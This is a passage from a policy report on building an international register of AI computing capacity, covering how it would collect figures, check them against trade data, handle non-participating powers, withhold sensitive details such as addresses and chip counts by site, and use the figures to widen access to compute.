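Starting with chipmakers would be quickest, because chips from five designers provide the large majority of the world's AI compute. But their sales records can show the wrong country. In its fiscal year ending in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there, because many buyers use Singapore for invoicing. Even the shipping address may belong to a company that assembles servers and sends them elsewhere. Chipmakers would need to report the final destination of their chips, or state that they don't know it.

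Governments can make companies report their computing capacity, but governments' own figures may be the least reliable. A government that wants to look like an AI power could count chips it has ordered but not yet received, while one that fears American sanctions could leave out its best machines. A poor country applying for subsidised compute would have reason to understate its capacity. The same government might even send different totals to different bodies.

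A sensible system would have chipmakers report deliveries every quarter and operators report once a year on the chips they hold. A national authority would collect operators' reports and add customs data. An international secretariat would compare the three sets of figures and publish the results. Reporting only through governments would be simpler, but the secretariat would have nothing to compare the governments' figures with.

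The secretariat also has no obvious host. The OECD has the methods, but its members are mostly wealthy countries. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, insists in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone. The UN has the membership, but its AI bodies are temporary for now. Tanner and colleagues note that the Panel has a three-year remit and the Dialogue is mandated to meet only once more.

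JODI avoided this problem by letting each country send the common form to an organisation it already belonged to. For compute, the OECD could collect the forms from its members, and the ITU, the UN agency that already gathers telecommunications statistics from governments, could collect them from other countries. One of the two would have to maintain the definitions and the list of site codes.

Companies could also run a trial without waiting for a treaty. In July 2026 the ITU's new AI for Good Global Commission brought heads of state together with executives including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Amazon's Andy Jassy and Microsoft's Brad Smith. Its stated priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. If those three companies agreed to fill in the form for the Commission's member countries, which include Rwanda, Namibia and Togo, officials would learn within a year which entries operators could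 complete.

### Checking the figures against trade

An agency can test a country's report with simple arithmetic, because chips don't appear or vanish on their own:

Expected stock = last year's stock + imports + domestic production − exports − retirements

Suppose a country that makes no AI chips had 25,000 of them a year ago and has since imported 30,000, re-exported 5,000 and retired 2,000. It should now have 25,000 + 30,000 − 5,000 − 2,000 = 48,000, but it reports 40,000. The missing 8,000 are a sixth of the expected stock. Concealment is only one of many possible explanations.

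| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Imported chips are still in storage | Warehouse records; a matching rise in next year's report |
| Some operators are below the threshold or failed to report | Sellers' customer lists; a survey of small buyers |
| Operators counted two-chip packages as single chips | Exact model numbers on invoices |
| Customs counted other products as AI chips | Exporters' invoices and product codes |
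| Chips left without being declared | Other countries' import records; serial numbers that turn up abroad |
| Operators retired more chips than they recorded | Scrap dealers' receipts, warranty returns |
| Last year's stock was too high | A fresh audit of last year's returns |
| A military or other secret site has them | Unexplained electricity use, satellite images, a confidential declaration |
| An operator deliberately under-reported | Inspection of a random sample of racks |

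Storage could explain much of the gap. If imports arrive evenly through the year and installation takes three months, as Epoch AI assumes in one of its estimates, 7,500 of the 30,000 imported chips would still be in storage on 31 December. If last year's figure also covered only installed chips, and 2,500 were then in storage, those 2,500 have since been installed and must be added. The expected number of installed chips is therefore 48,000 + 2,500 − 7,500 = 43,000, and the gap shrinks from 8,000 to 3,000.

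A misunderstanding about how to count could explain the whole gap. If 8,000 of the 40,000 reported items were GB200 packages, which contain two GPUs each, and operators had counted each package as one GPU, the true total would be 32,000 + 16,000 = 48,000 GPUs. An official could discover this from the invoices in an afternoon.

Extra retirements are unlikely to explain the gap, by the same arithmetic. To account for all of it, the country would have had to retire 10,000 chips, or 40% of last year's stock, instead of 2,000. A large operator might have replaced an old cluster, but it should then be able to produce records of what it did with the chips.

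Electricity use is a useful but weak test of whether the missing chips are at a secret site. If they were B200s, running them and their supporting equipment would take about 17 megawatts. A meter could detect that at a supposedly empty building. An analyst estimating the power of a 100-megawatt campus from its cooling equipment could easily miss it, because such estimates can be off by more than 17 megawatts.

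Before sending inspectors, an agency would want to know how large a gap honest mistakes could produce. Suppose the typical error is 2,500 chips for last year's stock, 3,000 for imports, 1,000 each for re-exports and retirements, and 2,000 for the new report. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(2,500² + 3,000² + 1,000² + 1,000² + 2,000²) ≈ 4,600

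The gap of 8,000 is about 1.7 times that. If the errors follow a normal distribution, honest reporters would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. Among a hundred honest countries, about eight would show such a gap in any year, so it would be reasonable to send a letter with questions but not to make an accusation. With errors half as large, the gap would be 3.5 times the typical error, and an innocent explanation would need a cause other than ordinary imprecision.

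The agency should run the check separately for each chip model. A shortage of 8,000 chips would be about 500 H100e if they were V100s but 20,000 H100e if they were B200s. In a combined total, a country's surplus of one model could also cancel out its shortage of another.

JODI's form has a line for the "statistical difference" left over when a country's oil figures don't balance. A compute register needs a similar line, carried forward publicly so that a later delivery, audit or discovery could explain the difference. If the agency instead accepted 40,000 as the starting point for next year, the 8,000 chips would drop out of the accounts permanently.

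Even a perfect match would not prove that a report was complete. If smugglers bring 10,000 chips into a country and their buyers don't report them, the country's reported imports and stock will both be 10,000 too low, so they will still match. The gap would appear only in a comparison of chipmakers' worldwide sales with the stocks that all countries reported. Investigators would then have to trace serial numbers or resellers' accounts to find out where the missing chips were.

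### If the United States or China stays out

The United States and China might both refuse to take part. The United States attended the Geneva meeting only at working level, and its executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI relies on voluntary cooperation and disclaims any mandatory licensing, as Tanner and colleagues describe. China is building its own forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries have signed its founding agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) judges that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on either country and would do the most good by helping others agree on common standards.

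If chipmakers' sales gave a reliable world total and every other country reported, one missing country's total could be worked out by subtraction. The estimate would be more precise for a country with a large share of the world's computing capacity. Epoch AI's estimates imply that, of about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, some 14.4 million were in the United States and 2 million in China. If the world total were uncertain by 10%, or 2 million, that uncertainty would equal about 14% of the US total but all of China's.

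| Absent country | Result of subtraction | Range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 12.4–16.4 million | ±14% |
| China | 2 million | 0–4 million | ±100% |

If one country didn't report, subtracting every other country's capacity from the world total would give an estimate of its capacity. That estimate would be good enough for most purposes for the United States but almost worthless for China. If neither reported, subtraction would give only their combined total. Outside evidence is also better for the United States than for China.

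Other governments could recover some of the missing detail by requiring American and Chinese companies to report any chips in the host country, just as a central bank can require figures from the local branch of a foreign bank. This would cover a good deal of compute, because American companies run many large data centres abroad.

They could not recover data on rentals of chips located in the United States. When Kenya's Qhala rents chips abroad, the chips may be in the United States and have an American owner, and Kenya's government has no authority over either the location or the owner. If the United States did not report, the register would miss much of the compute that people in poorer countries use and would make those countries look worse off than they are. Kenya could ask its own universities and start-ups what they rent and from whom. That would be slower and less complete than asking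 three or four cloud companies, but it would produce an estimate without American help.

The two powers' rival groupings might also produce some of the data. The United States leads Pax Silica, a partnership on chip and mineral supply chains with 24 signatories. The State Department plans a system to certify and track shipments of semiconductors and AI equipment, starting with a trial at Panama's ports and customs. The system's records could provide the import and export figures for the consistency check if members agreed to share totals. But members may prefer to keep the records private, because the system is meant to secure supply chains and speed up trade.

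In the meantime, smaller countries could agree on what "installed chip", "owner" and "user" mean. This would fit Costa Rica's suggestion at the Geneva meeting to aim for a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House takes to include shared terms and consistent documents. Countries that used the same reporting form from the start would not have to convert their records if the large powers joined later.

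Experience with international banking statistics suggests that countries might agree to report their computing capacity. The United States has long contributed to the statistics of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), and China joined the locational series with figures for the end of 2015, almost forty years after the quarterly data begin. Contributing central banks can see some figures that the BIS does not publish, which gives countries a reason to take part. A compute register could also give its contributors access to unpublished figures. For poorer countries, a place in a regional GPU pool or a grant from the proposed Global Fund on AI would probably be a stronger incentive.

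## What harm could publication do, and what should be withheld?

An international secretariat that received the forms described above would know the model, number and owner of the chips at every large site. Publishing all of this could help attackers choose targets and help cloud companies avoid competing. But if the secretariat published too little, donors would lack information about the countries with the least compute.

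### Attacks on data centres

Data centres became military targets in 2026. In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of those sites. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex, then one belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Yandex sites housed all three of the company's working supercomputers, which run on Nvidia A100s that Russia will struggle to replace.

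Information about these sites was already public. The Council on Foreign Relations cites Yandex's blog for the supercomputers' locations. A Russian state news agency reported in 2024 that the Sberbank site would host the country's biggest supercomputer, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Neither account shows that Ukraine used this information, and it may not have needed to, since large data centres can't be moved and most are above ground.

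Secrecy did not protect Stargate UAE, an AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi. In April, Iran's armed forces threatened it in a video that included a map of its location. The location was not publicly known, but two people familiar with the matter confirmed a site near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The video cuts from a blurred satellite view to sharp footage of the campus, with a caption saying that nothing stayed hidden, "though hidden by Google" (The Next Web, 2026). The UAE now seems likely to spread the rest of the planned 5-gigawatt campus over several sites, and is considering air defences and underground buildings, measures that could help even if an attacker knows the locations.

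A small group without satellites or spies could gain more from a public list. In January 2026 attackers damaged Berlin's electricity supply. In response, Germany's governing coalition decided in *Schutz Kritischer Infrastrukturen durch angemessene Transparenzregeln* (2026) to put security ahead of transparency for selected critical infrastructure and to seek changes to European publication requirements. But heise online's *Security First* reports only a suspicion that the attackers used public site plans. It also quotes a critic, Manuel Atug, who argues that transparency is essential in a democracy and protects against accidents.

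A draft law to carry out the German plan was leaked on 5 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Erneuter Angriff auf die Informationsfreiheit in Deutschland* (2026). Reuter (2026) reported in *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“* that the federal data protection commissioner called the plans legally questionable. If the final law covers data centres, the public could learn less from the country that has supplied the most reports to the EU's database.

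US officials have also warned of possible extremist attacks on data centres. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* reports that the warnings list photography and attending demonstrations as suspicious, which critics say could cast suspicion on lawful protest.

Many data centre addresses are easy to find. The Federation of American Scientists guide to satellite imagery gives exact coordinates for about a dozen data centres in five countries and names several public directories that list more. Google publishes a directory of its own sites. Readers would therefore lose little if a compute register left out addresses, but leaving them out would barely protect the best-known sites.

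The number of chips at each site is more sensitive, because satellites cannot see indoors. An attacker looking at ten similar buildings could use published counts to find the one with 100,000 new chips. A register should therefore keep both addresses and chip counts by site confidential. National totals would help an attacker much less.

Tenants' names would be more useful to spies. Someone who knew which building housed a leading developer's models could try to rent space or get a job as a technician there. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, discusses the risk of sharing a data centre and suggests rules on access, staff screening, foreign ownership and equipment. Data centres need such rules with or without a register, but the register should still leave out tenants' names.

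### Trade secrets and collusion

Detailed figures can reveal a company's costs. Suppose a cloud company tells investors that it spent $2.8 billion on AI chips, and a register shows that it added 100,000 that year. Competitors could work out that it paid $28,000 per chip, and would know what discount to demand from the same supplier. They would also learn from the opening dates of its next data centres when it expected to need new customers.

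In practice, the calculation would rarely be that easy, because few companies report chip spending separately. Large competitors can also buy estimates already, since the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies a model of data centre capacity that draws on satellite images, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Keeping last year's national totals secret would mainly disadvantage universities and small ministries that cannot afford such a service. The case for secrecy is stronger for negotiated prices, customers' names and unannounced plans.

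Collusion is a more serious concern because there are so few sellers. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) reports that three companies had 74% of the world's cloud market in 2023, and that Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market. Cloud companies could keep rental prices high by all adding fewer chips. This is hard to sustain because each would be tempted to expand secretly and take the others' customers. Publishing frequent figures for each company would let the others see when one expanded and respond before it gained much.

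Competition law can treat an exchange of sensitive information as illegal even when companies never agree on a price. In the leading European case, tractor manufacturers in Britain shared detailed figures on each other's sales, taken from government vehicle registration forms. A few firms made most of the sales in that market. The European Commission banned the exchange in 1992, and the EU's highest court upheld the ban in 1998.

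The age of the figures matters because a company can't punish a competitor for a price cut or expansion that it learns about too late. In the tractor case, the Commission accepted that figures for individual firms were historic once they were more than a year old. Under its current guidelines, whether figures are historic depends on how the market works, including how often prices change, rather than on a fixed age. Aggregation matters because a total for many firms doesn't show which one expanded.

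American antitrust authorities once normally left an exchange of information between competitors alone if a third party ran it, the data were at least three months old, and each figure combined at least five firms, none with more than 25% of the total. A combined figure for the five hyperscalers would have failed this test, because Google alone owns about 35% of their compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. The authorities withdrew this guidance in 2023, and a senior official warned that modern algorithms could work out competitors' strategies even from old or aggregated data.

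Publication by a government can weaken competition even though companies that report under a legal duty, unlike those that exchange information voluntarily, have not agreed on anything. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to help buyers. Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They considered rising demand and a lack of capacity as explanations, but judged it more likely that the published figures had helped sellers stop undercutting each other.

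The Danish case involved published prices, so it is only indirect evidence about chip counts. A yearly count of installed chips, published a year late, would be a poor way to police a secret agreement in a market growing this fast. The largest companies also do not appear to be holding back on investment. The OECD puts the capital spending of the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. They would have more reason to hold back in a surplus, when new chips push down rental prices.

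Planned capacity is riskier to publish than installed capacity. A company could report a low figure for 2028 to signal that it would limit its expansion if others did too, then revise the figure after seeing theirs. The planned-capacity column of the reporting form should therefore go only to regulators, or be published only as a total for many firms. The OECD advises governments to improve market transparency, which can help customers compare suppliers and new companies find a gap in the market, but neither group needs one company's unannounced plans.

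### Rankings, races and leverage

Newspapers would quickly turn a published table of countries into a ranking, even if it listed them alphabetically. A government near the bottom might then build a showpiece data centre, even if renting chips abroad would serve its researchers better. There is no direct evidence of this for AI compute, but other rankings have distorted governments' behaviour. The World Bank ended its *Doing Business* ranking in 2021 after an investigation found that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior management. Publishing each country's total alongside the chip-hours used by researchers might make an idle showpiece less attractive.

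A leading country might expand its computing capacity faster if it saw a competitor catching up. Accurate figures can also calm fears of being overtaken. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs helped to show in 1961 that it had very few. The United States kept building missiles anyway, so accurate figures do not guarantee restraint. Epoch AI already publishes estimates for the United States and China, so an official register might change their behaviour less than it would change the position of countries with no estimate.

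A register could also show exporters which countries depend on them. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) argues that the country that leads in supplying compute worldwide will have leverage over the rules for its use. She therefore recommends that the United States keep the most advanced training at home and in its closest allies, while supplying less powerful compute to other partners. She hopes this would crowd out China and draw undecided countries closer to the United States. Suppliers can also ask for concessions in return for access. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

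The same leverage gives the countries on the other side of such deals reason for concern. The OECD warns that reliance on imported AI services exposes countries to high prices, interruptions, export controls and selective access to the best models. McNeil (2026) warns in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that a global AI fund could reinforce this dependence if it relied on donations from technology companies. Egan acknowledges the concern. The United States introduced limits on chip exports to most countries in January 2025 and later rescinded them, but in her view they had already shown that it was willing and able to control access, and even close allies have called for alternatives to American compute.

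Publication could worsen this imbalance or reduce it, depending on which figures are released. The United States already has export licence records, and its companies know what they have sold and to whom. A dependent country usually knows only its own position. It could learn from a register how much its neighbours rely on the same supplier, and whether they might bargain together or share a second source. An exporter would gain most from figures it does not already have, such as a country's stock of Huawei chips or the age of its hardware, which would show how soon that country must buy again.

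Countries at risk of sanctions have more to lose from publication, so they would probably withhold their figures, as Chinese supercomputer owners did when they stopped entering the TOP500.

### Six invented sites

These objections justify withholding addresses, chip counts by site, tenants' names, negotiated prices and individual companies' unannounced plans. National totals and the yearly holdings of the largest owners are much safer to publish. But a national total can still reveal a company's figures, as shown by an invented example with three countries and six sites, where all the chips are the same model.

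| Site | Country | Owner | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Firm P | 61,400 |
| 2 | X | Firm Q | 23,800 |
| 3 | X | Firm R | 4,700 |
| 4 | X | Public university | 40 |
| 5 | Y | Firm P | 2,300 |
| 6 | Z | Firm S | 700 |

The secretariat could protect the owners in several ways.

| Remedy | What the public would see | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 1,000 chips | Sites 1, 2, 3 and 5 | The university and all of Z disappear |
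| Two-year delay | All six sites, two years late | Old figures; no protection from attack |
| Rounding to the nearest 5,000 | 60,000; 25,000; 5,000; 0; 0; 0 | Y and Z seem to have no chips |
| National totals | X 89,940; Y 2,300; Z 700 | Exact holdings of P in Y and S in Z |
| National totals, blank below three firms | X 89,940 | Nothing on Y or Z |
| Confidential tier | Only the public tables; regulators see every row | Outsiders cannot check the rest |

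Delaying publication answers the collusion objection much better than the security one. At a growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's compute would grow nearly sevenfold in two years, so two-year-old figures would reveal little about a company's current position or plans. The data centre would still be at the same address, so the delay would not protect the building.

Rounding needs to suit the size of the number. Rounding to one significant digit would give the six sites 60,000, 20,000, 5,000, 40, 2,000 and 700 chips. This keeps the small countries visible but does not disguise the two smallest sites, whose figures were already round.

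Statistical agencies commonly leave a table cell blank when fewer than three firms contribute to it. If two firms contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's, whereas with three, each would learn only the sum of the other two.

The secretariat must also ensure that no one can work out the withheld figures by subtraction. If it published X's total of 89,940 and a world total of 92,940, anyone could see that Y and Z had 3,000 chips between them. Firm P, knowing it has 2,300 of them in Y, could work out that S has 700 in Z. The secretariat would have to withhold one of the two totals or round both. Rounded to the nearest 10,000, both would be 90,000, and the true difference could be anything up to 10,000.

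A total covering three firms may still reveal too much if one firm is dominant. Firm Q could subtract its own 23,800 chips from X's total and get 66,140, only 8% more than P has. Some statistical offices therefore also withhold a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within, say, 10%. Under that rule X's total would be withheld too, and the public would have no figures for any of the three countries.

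### Countries with one provider

In the 2023 cloud census, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had a single cloud region with GPUs, and no other country in South America had any. A three-firm rule applied to those results would have left no published figures for AI compute anywhere on the continent. A real register might include local firms that the census missed, but many poor countries would probably still have fewer than three.

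A country with no chips would be easier to report on, because a zero reveals no company's holdings. If its neighbour's figure were confidential, a donor could see that the first country had no chips but could not tell whether the neighbour had 700 or 70,000. The table needs separate marks for zero, confidential and not reported, because a donor who saw empty cells for both countries might think that neither had any chips.

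Publishing broad ranges instead of exact figures would solve much of the problem. The table could put Y at 1,000–9,999 chips and Z at 100–999. Firm S's competitors would learn its stock in Z only to within a factor of ten, and a development bank rarely needs to distinguish 700 chips from 800. The secretariat could also publish an exact figure if the company agreed, and a government that subsidised a data centre could make agreement a condition of the subsidy. Public universities do not compete to sell compute, so the three-firm rule need not apply to their machines.

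Another solution is to collect figures from users. If Y has twelve universities, each could report how many chip-hours it obtained, what it paid and how many requests its supplier refused. The total would then have twelve contributors, although only one company owns chips in Y. If that company supplied all twelve universities, the total would reveal its sales to them, but not its capacity or its other business.

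A confidential tier could give exact figures to regulators, and to donors that signed a secrecy agreement. Under a similar plan in Germany, operators of critical infrastructure would report the types and versions of their components only to the federal cybersecurity agency, according to heise online. The confidential tier's records would be a tempting target for spies, so national authorities should keep the addresses and send the secretariat only site codes. Secrecy could also benefit a sole provider that charges high prices, or a ministry that has neglected its universities. If the ministry claimed that there was plenty of compute, the country's researchers would need at least a published range to challenge it.

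## How would published figures lead to fairer access?

Published compute figures would widen access only if someone used them to make a different decision and suppliers or governments then changed what they did. This has sometimes happened in other fields, mostly where someone had the power to act on the figures, but there is little sign of it yet for AI compute. Funders would also need to know how many chip-hours people need and cannot get, which existing registers leave out.

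### How disclosure changes behaviour

Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, studied targeted transparency, their term for laws that make companies or public bodies publish particular facts to achieve a particular goal. Such a law works through a cycle in which companies publish the facts, readers choose differently, and the companies notice and change their conduct. *Full Disclosure* counts a law as effective only if the companies' new conduct advances the law's goal. Shoppers who read a nutrition label, for example, might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat and be no healthier.

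A compute register could fail in the same way. A donor might ignore it, or respond by paying for a data centre whose owner rents all the chips to foreign customers. The register would succeed only if researchers ended up with more computing time.

People are more likely to use a figure if it is valuable to them, easy to understand and available when they decide. Los Angeles County has made restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window since 1998, so customers see it as they choose where to eat. Aid officials usually assess a country before approving a project there. They would be more likely to use compute figures in the assessment form than figures on a separate website.

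Information is of little use to people who have no choice. *Full Disclosure* gives the example of a town with only one restaurant. A university that can't afford any cloud company's prices is in a similar position, so a table of who owns the world's chips would not help it directly. The most likely users of such a table are institutions with money or legal powers.

| User | Decision | Most useful figure | Who must respond |
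|---|---|---|---|
| Aid funder | Which country or university to support | Chip-hours needed but not obtained | Cloud companies or public computing centres that supply the hours |
| Ministry | Whether to build, rent or subsidise | Use of existing chips, length of waiting lists | Public computing centres and universities |
| Competition authority | Whether to block a merger or impose rules | Market shares, prices, number of customers who switch | Dominant companies |
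| Large buyer | Which supplier to use | Price and available capacity | Competing suppliers |

Suppliers also have to notice why users behave differently. Weil, Fung and colleagues (2006) judged in *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* that the most important condition for success was that both sides build the information into their decisions. A company with $100 billion in sales might never notice if a donor moved $5 million of business to a supplier that served more universities.

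Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) argue in *Targeting Transparency* that disclosure is a poor choice when there is no agreed measure. There is an agreed way to count chips but not to measure the need for them. Organizations can also improve a published score without helping anyone. Hospitals that had to report death rates, for example, had a reason to turn away the sickest patients. If a register scored cloud companies by the number of universities they served, a company could score well by giving a hundred universities only ten chip-hours each.

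A small experiment could show whether a proposed table would be useful. Researchers could give one group of aid officials a map of chips and another a table of unmet need, then ask both groups which country they would fund. Regulators rarely run such tests. *How Effective are Federally Mandated Information Disclosures?*, a review of major US rules from 2008 to 2013, found that agencies seldom based disclosure requirements on controlled studies of whether people understood them better.

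### Evidence from restaurants, water and mining

The evidence for the Los Angeles restaurant grades, a famous success story, has weakened. An early comparison with the rest of California found that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reported that this result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the grades began, and nearby counties that had not changed their grading saw the same fall. Anyone who credited a compute register with improving access would need to make a similar comparison with countries outside the register.

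Drinking water provides firmer evidence. US water suppliers must report contaminants to their customers every year, and large ones must mail the report. Bennear and Olmstead estimated that this requirement cut large suppliers' violations in Massachusetts by 30–44%. Households can rarely change their water supplier, so the suppliers were probably responding to the risk of complaints and embarrassment.

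Disclosure can therefore influence even a monopoly. But the water reports compared each supplier with a legal limit, and no law sets a minimum amount of computing time that a cloud company must offer universities. A government could set one for data centres it subsidises. If an operator promised 10% of its chip-hours to universities, the government could publish how many the operator delivered each year.

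The closest international precedent is the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), launched in 2003. Member governments publish what oil, gas and mining companies pay them, under the supervision of a committee of officials, companies and civil society groups. *Has the EITI been successful?*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, reviewed 50 evaluations completed by early 2017. It found that EITI had succeeded in setting a standard and getting members to report. It also found relatively strong evidence that members attracted more foreign investment, but little evidence that corruption had generally fallen or that living standards had risen.

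Some later results are more favourable. CERDI (2024), a French development research centre, reports that EITI raised growth in income per person by 0.69 percentage points. The study compared changes in growth between members and non-members across 99 developing countries from 1995 to 2019, and found an effect only in the short and medium term. *An assessment of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI)* found that members' corruption scores improved, especially in countries that fully met the standard, although many leading studies had found otherwise. Governments that are already reforming may be more likely to join, so EITI's own effect is hard to isolate.

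*Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (2026), commissioned for Germany's development ministry (BMZ), gives conflicting results for the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Its statistical analysis links EITI membership to significantly higher foreign investment there, but its case study, which rests on only two interviews, reports no significant gain from the country's transparency reforms. Its finding that transparency has little impact without enforcement is more plausible. In Zambia, governance improved while authorities were following up on what the EITI reports revealed.

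In another case, disclosure clearly changed companies' conduct. European countries and Canada began requiring oil, gas and mining companies to publish their payments to foreign governments, but the rules started at different times. *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures* (Rauter, 2020) could therefore compare companies that had to disclose with competitors that did not. The disclosing companies paid host governments more but invested less and obtained fewer licences than their competitors. The effects were stronger for companies at high risk of public shaming. If only European cloud companies had to report where their chips were, they might similarly lose business abroad to American and Chinese companies that did not. A host country could avoid this by requiring reports from every operator on its territory.

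Governments sometimes benefit from information they never publish. Large multinational companies file reports that break down their activities and taxes by country, and tax authorities exchange these reports. Boie, Wegener and Olbert found in *Don't Fear the Sunlight* that foreign investment and corporate tax revenue both rose in developing countries after those countries gained access to the reports. A ministry could likewise use confidential compute figures to negotiate with a supplier.

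The evidence on mining and tax also concerns money that companies already owed to governments. A compute register would show who has chips but would not give anyone a claim to use them. It would probably have less effect unless a funder or regulator had already decided to act.

### Has a compute figure changed a decision?

Policymakers have wanted compute figures for years. *Computing to win*, a report by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, examined forty national AI plans and found they devoted an average of 269 words out of 23,202 to compute. It quotes an OECD official who thought some governments were making large investments without being well informed. One of its two authors worked for Nvidia, which profits when governments buy more chips.

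Britain provides the nearest example of a decision based on compute figures. In March 2023 a government-commissioned review reported that the country had 1.3% of the capacity on the TOP500 list and ranked tenth. The review recommended buying AI chips for researchers. Later that month the government announced about £900 million for computing, and in November it announced £300 million for two AI supercomputers, including Isambard-AI.

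The ranking may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from other influences. The review also gathered evidence of what researchers needed, and the government commissioned it because it was already interested in the subject. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing and AI projects, but less than a year later it promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Changes in the budget explain these reversals better than changes in Britain's ranking.

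Even if the ranking was decisive, it led a rich country to buy more compute for itself. There appears to be no documented case of a donor or cloud company providing compute to an underserved country because of a published figure, though this may have happened without anyone recording the reason. Funders could document future cases by stating in grant announcements which figures they used.

### Two countries that need four million chip-hours

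The choice of figure can determine who gets help. In this invented example, countries X and Y each need 4 million chip-hours a year.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in the country | 0 | 500 |
| Chip-hours needed | 4 million | 4 million |
| Chip-hours obtained | 3 million, all from abroad | 0.5 million |
| Unmet need | 1 million (25%) | 3.5 million (88%) |

Donors would help X if they went by a map of chip locations, because it has no chips, but they would help Y if they went by figures on unmet need, because its researchers get only an eighth of the computing capacity they need.

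Y's shortage is odd because 500 chips running all year would provide 4.38 million chip-hours, more than the country needs. Suppose foreign customers use 2.9 million of these hours, Y's own researchers use 0.5 million, and power cuts waste the remaining 0.98 million. Backup power could then nearly triple the researchers' share without any new chips. If the chips were busy all year because foreign customers paid more, a subsidy for local users would help, while sending another 500 chips might only give their owner more capacity to rent abroad.

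A donor with figures on unmet need would still have to decide what to value. At $2 per chip-hour, a donor with $2 million could buy 1 million hours, enough to meet all of X's remaining need or to raise Y from 12.5% of its need to 37.5%. A donor that wanted to help the worst-off would choose Y, while one that wanted to fully equip a single research programme might choose X.

Need is also easy to exaggerate. If X claimed to need 8 million chip-hours, its unmet need would appear to be 5 million, and it would overtake Y. Some researchers might instead ask for too little, because they have never used a large cluster and don't know what they could do with one. A funder could have experts review a sample of applications, and could check how much of last year's allocation each applicant used. Both checks would be easier for a programme that already hands out computing time than for a statistical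 office.

### Local chips or remote access?

A shortage of electricity, skills, data or money often limits what a country can do with AI more than a shortage of local chips does. The World Bank describes compute as easy to trade across borders and advises governments to compare local data centres with regional and foreign ones. It cites an estimate that more than 60% of developing countries face serious problems with energy security. In Africa, undersea cables bring internet capacity to the coast, but too few lines carry it inland, which limits remote access to compute as well as local data centres.

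Skills can be even scarcer. Cloud companies often give free credits to start-ups and researchers, but the World Bank finds that many credits in developing countries go unused because too few people know how to set up and run the systems. According to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), only 9% of people aged 15 to 24 across 15 African countries have basic computer skills. The United Nations panel also concluded that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefits without investment in data, skills and institutions.

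Renting is also cheaper for anyone who needs chips only occasionally. At its launch price of $34,000, an H100 cost as much as 17,000 hours of rental at $2 an hour. A buyer who used it constantly would recover that price in just under two years. At 20% use, it would take almost ten years, and the chip would be badly out of date by then. Electricity, buildings and staff would add to the cost of owning. A ministry therefore needs to know how heavily its researchers would use a local machine before deciding to build one.

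The main argument for local chips is that others can withdraw remote access. A cloud company can cut off a customer in a day, and its home government can order it to do so. A country that owns its chips can keep using them through a dispute, at least until they break or become obsolete. But McNeil points out that a domestic company's data centre may still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and AI models.

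Some countries store data abroad on machines they own. Since 2017 Estonia has kept backups of important government data this way in Luxembourg, under legal protections like those of an embassy. A country with unreliable electricity could place AI chips abroad on similar terms. This would protect it from a cloud company's decisions, though it would still depend on the host country and on its own internet connection.

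The right balance between chips at home and chips rented abroad depends on the use. A government could keep fifty chips at home for a hospital service that has to keep running during a dispute, and rent a thousand abroad for research that can wait. People who only want to use finished AI services may need neither. At a UN-backed internet forum in 2025, Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI suggested using apps such as WhatsApp to reach people with poor connections, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025). That would let a farmer ask a chatbot for advice, but it would not help a local university train a model in the farmer's language.

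### Public computers and vouchers

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reviews public compute programmes and draws on interviews with more than twenty policymakers and experts. It describes four approaches: general-purpose supercomputers, machines designed for AI, networks of smaller centres, and payments towards commercial cloud services. Most existing programmes serve researchers.

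Programmes report their size in chips, money or hours, which makes them hard to compare. The table converts each figure into the most chip-hours the programme could provide, assuming that chips run all year and rent for $2 an hour.

| Programme | Reported size | Most chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | More than 38,000 chips | About 333 million a year |
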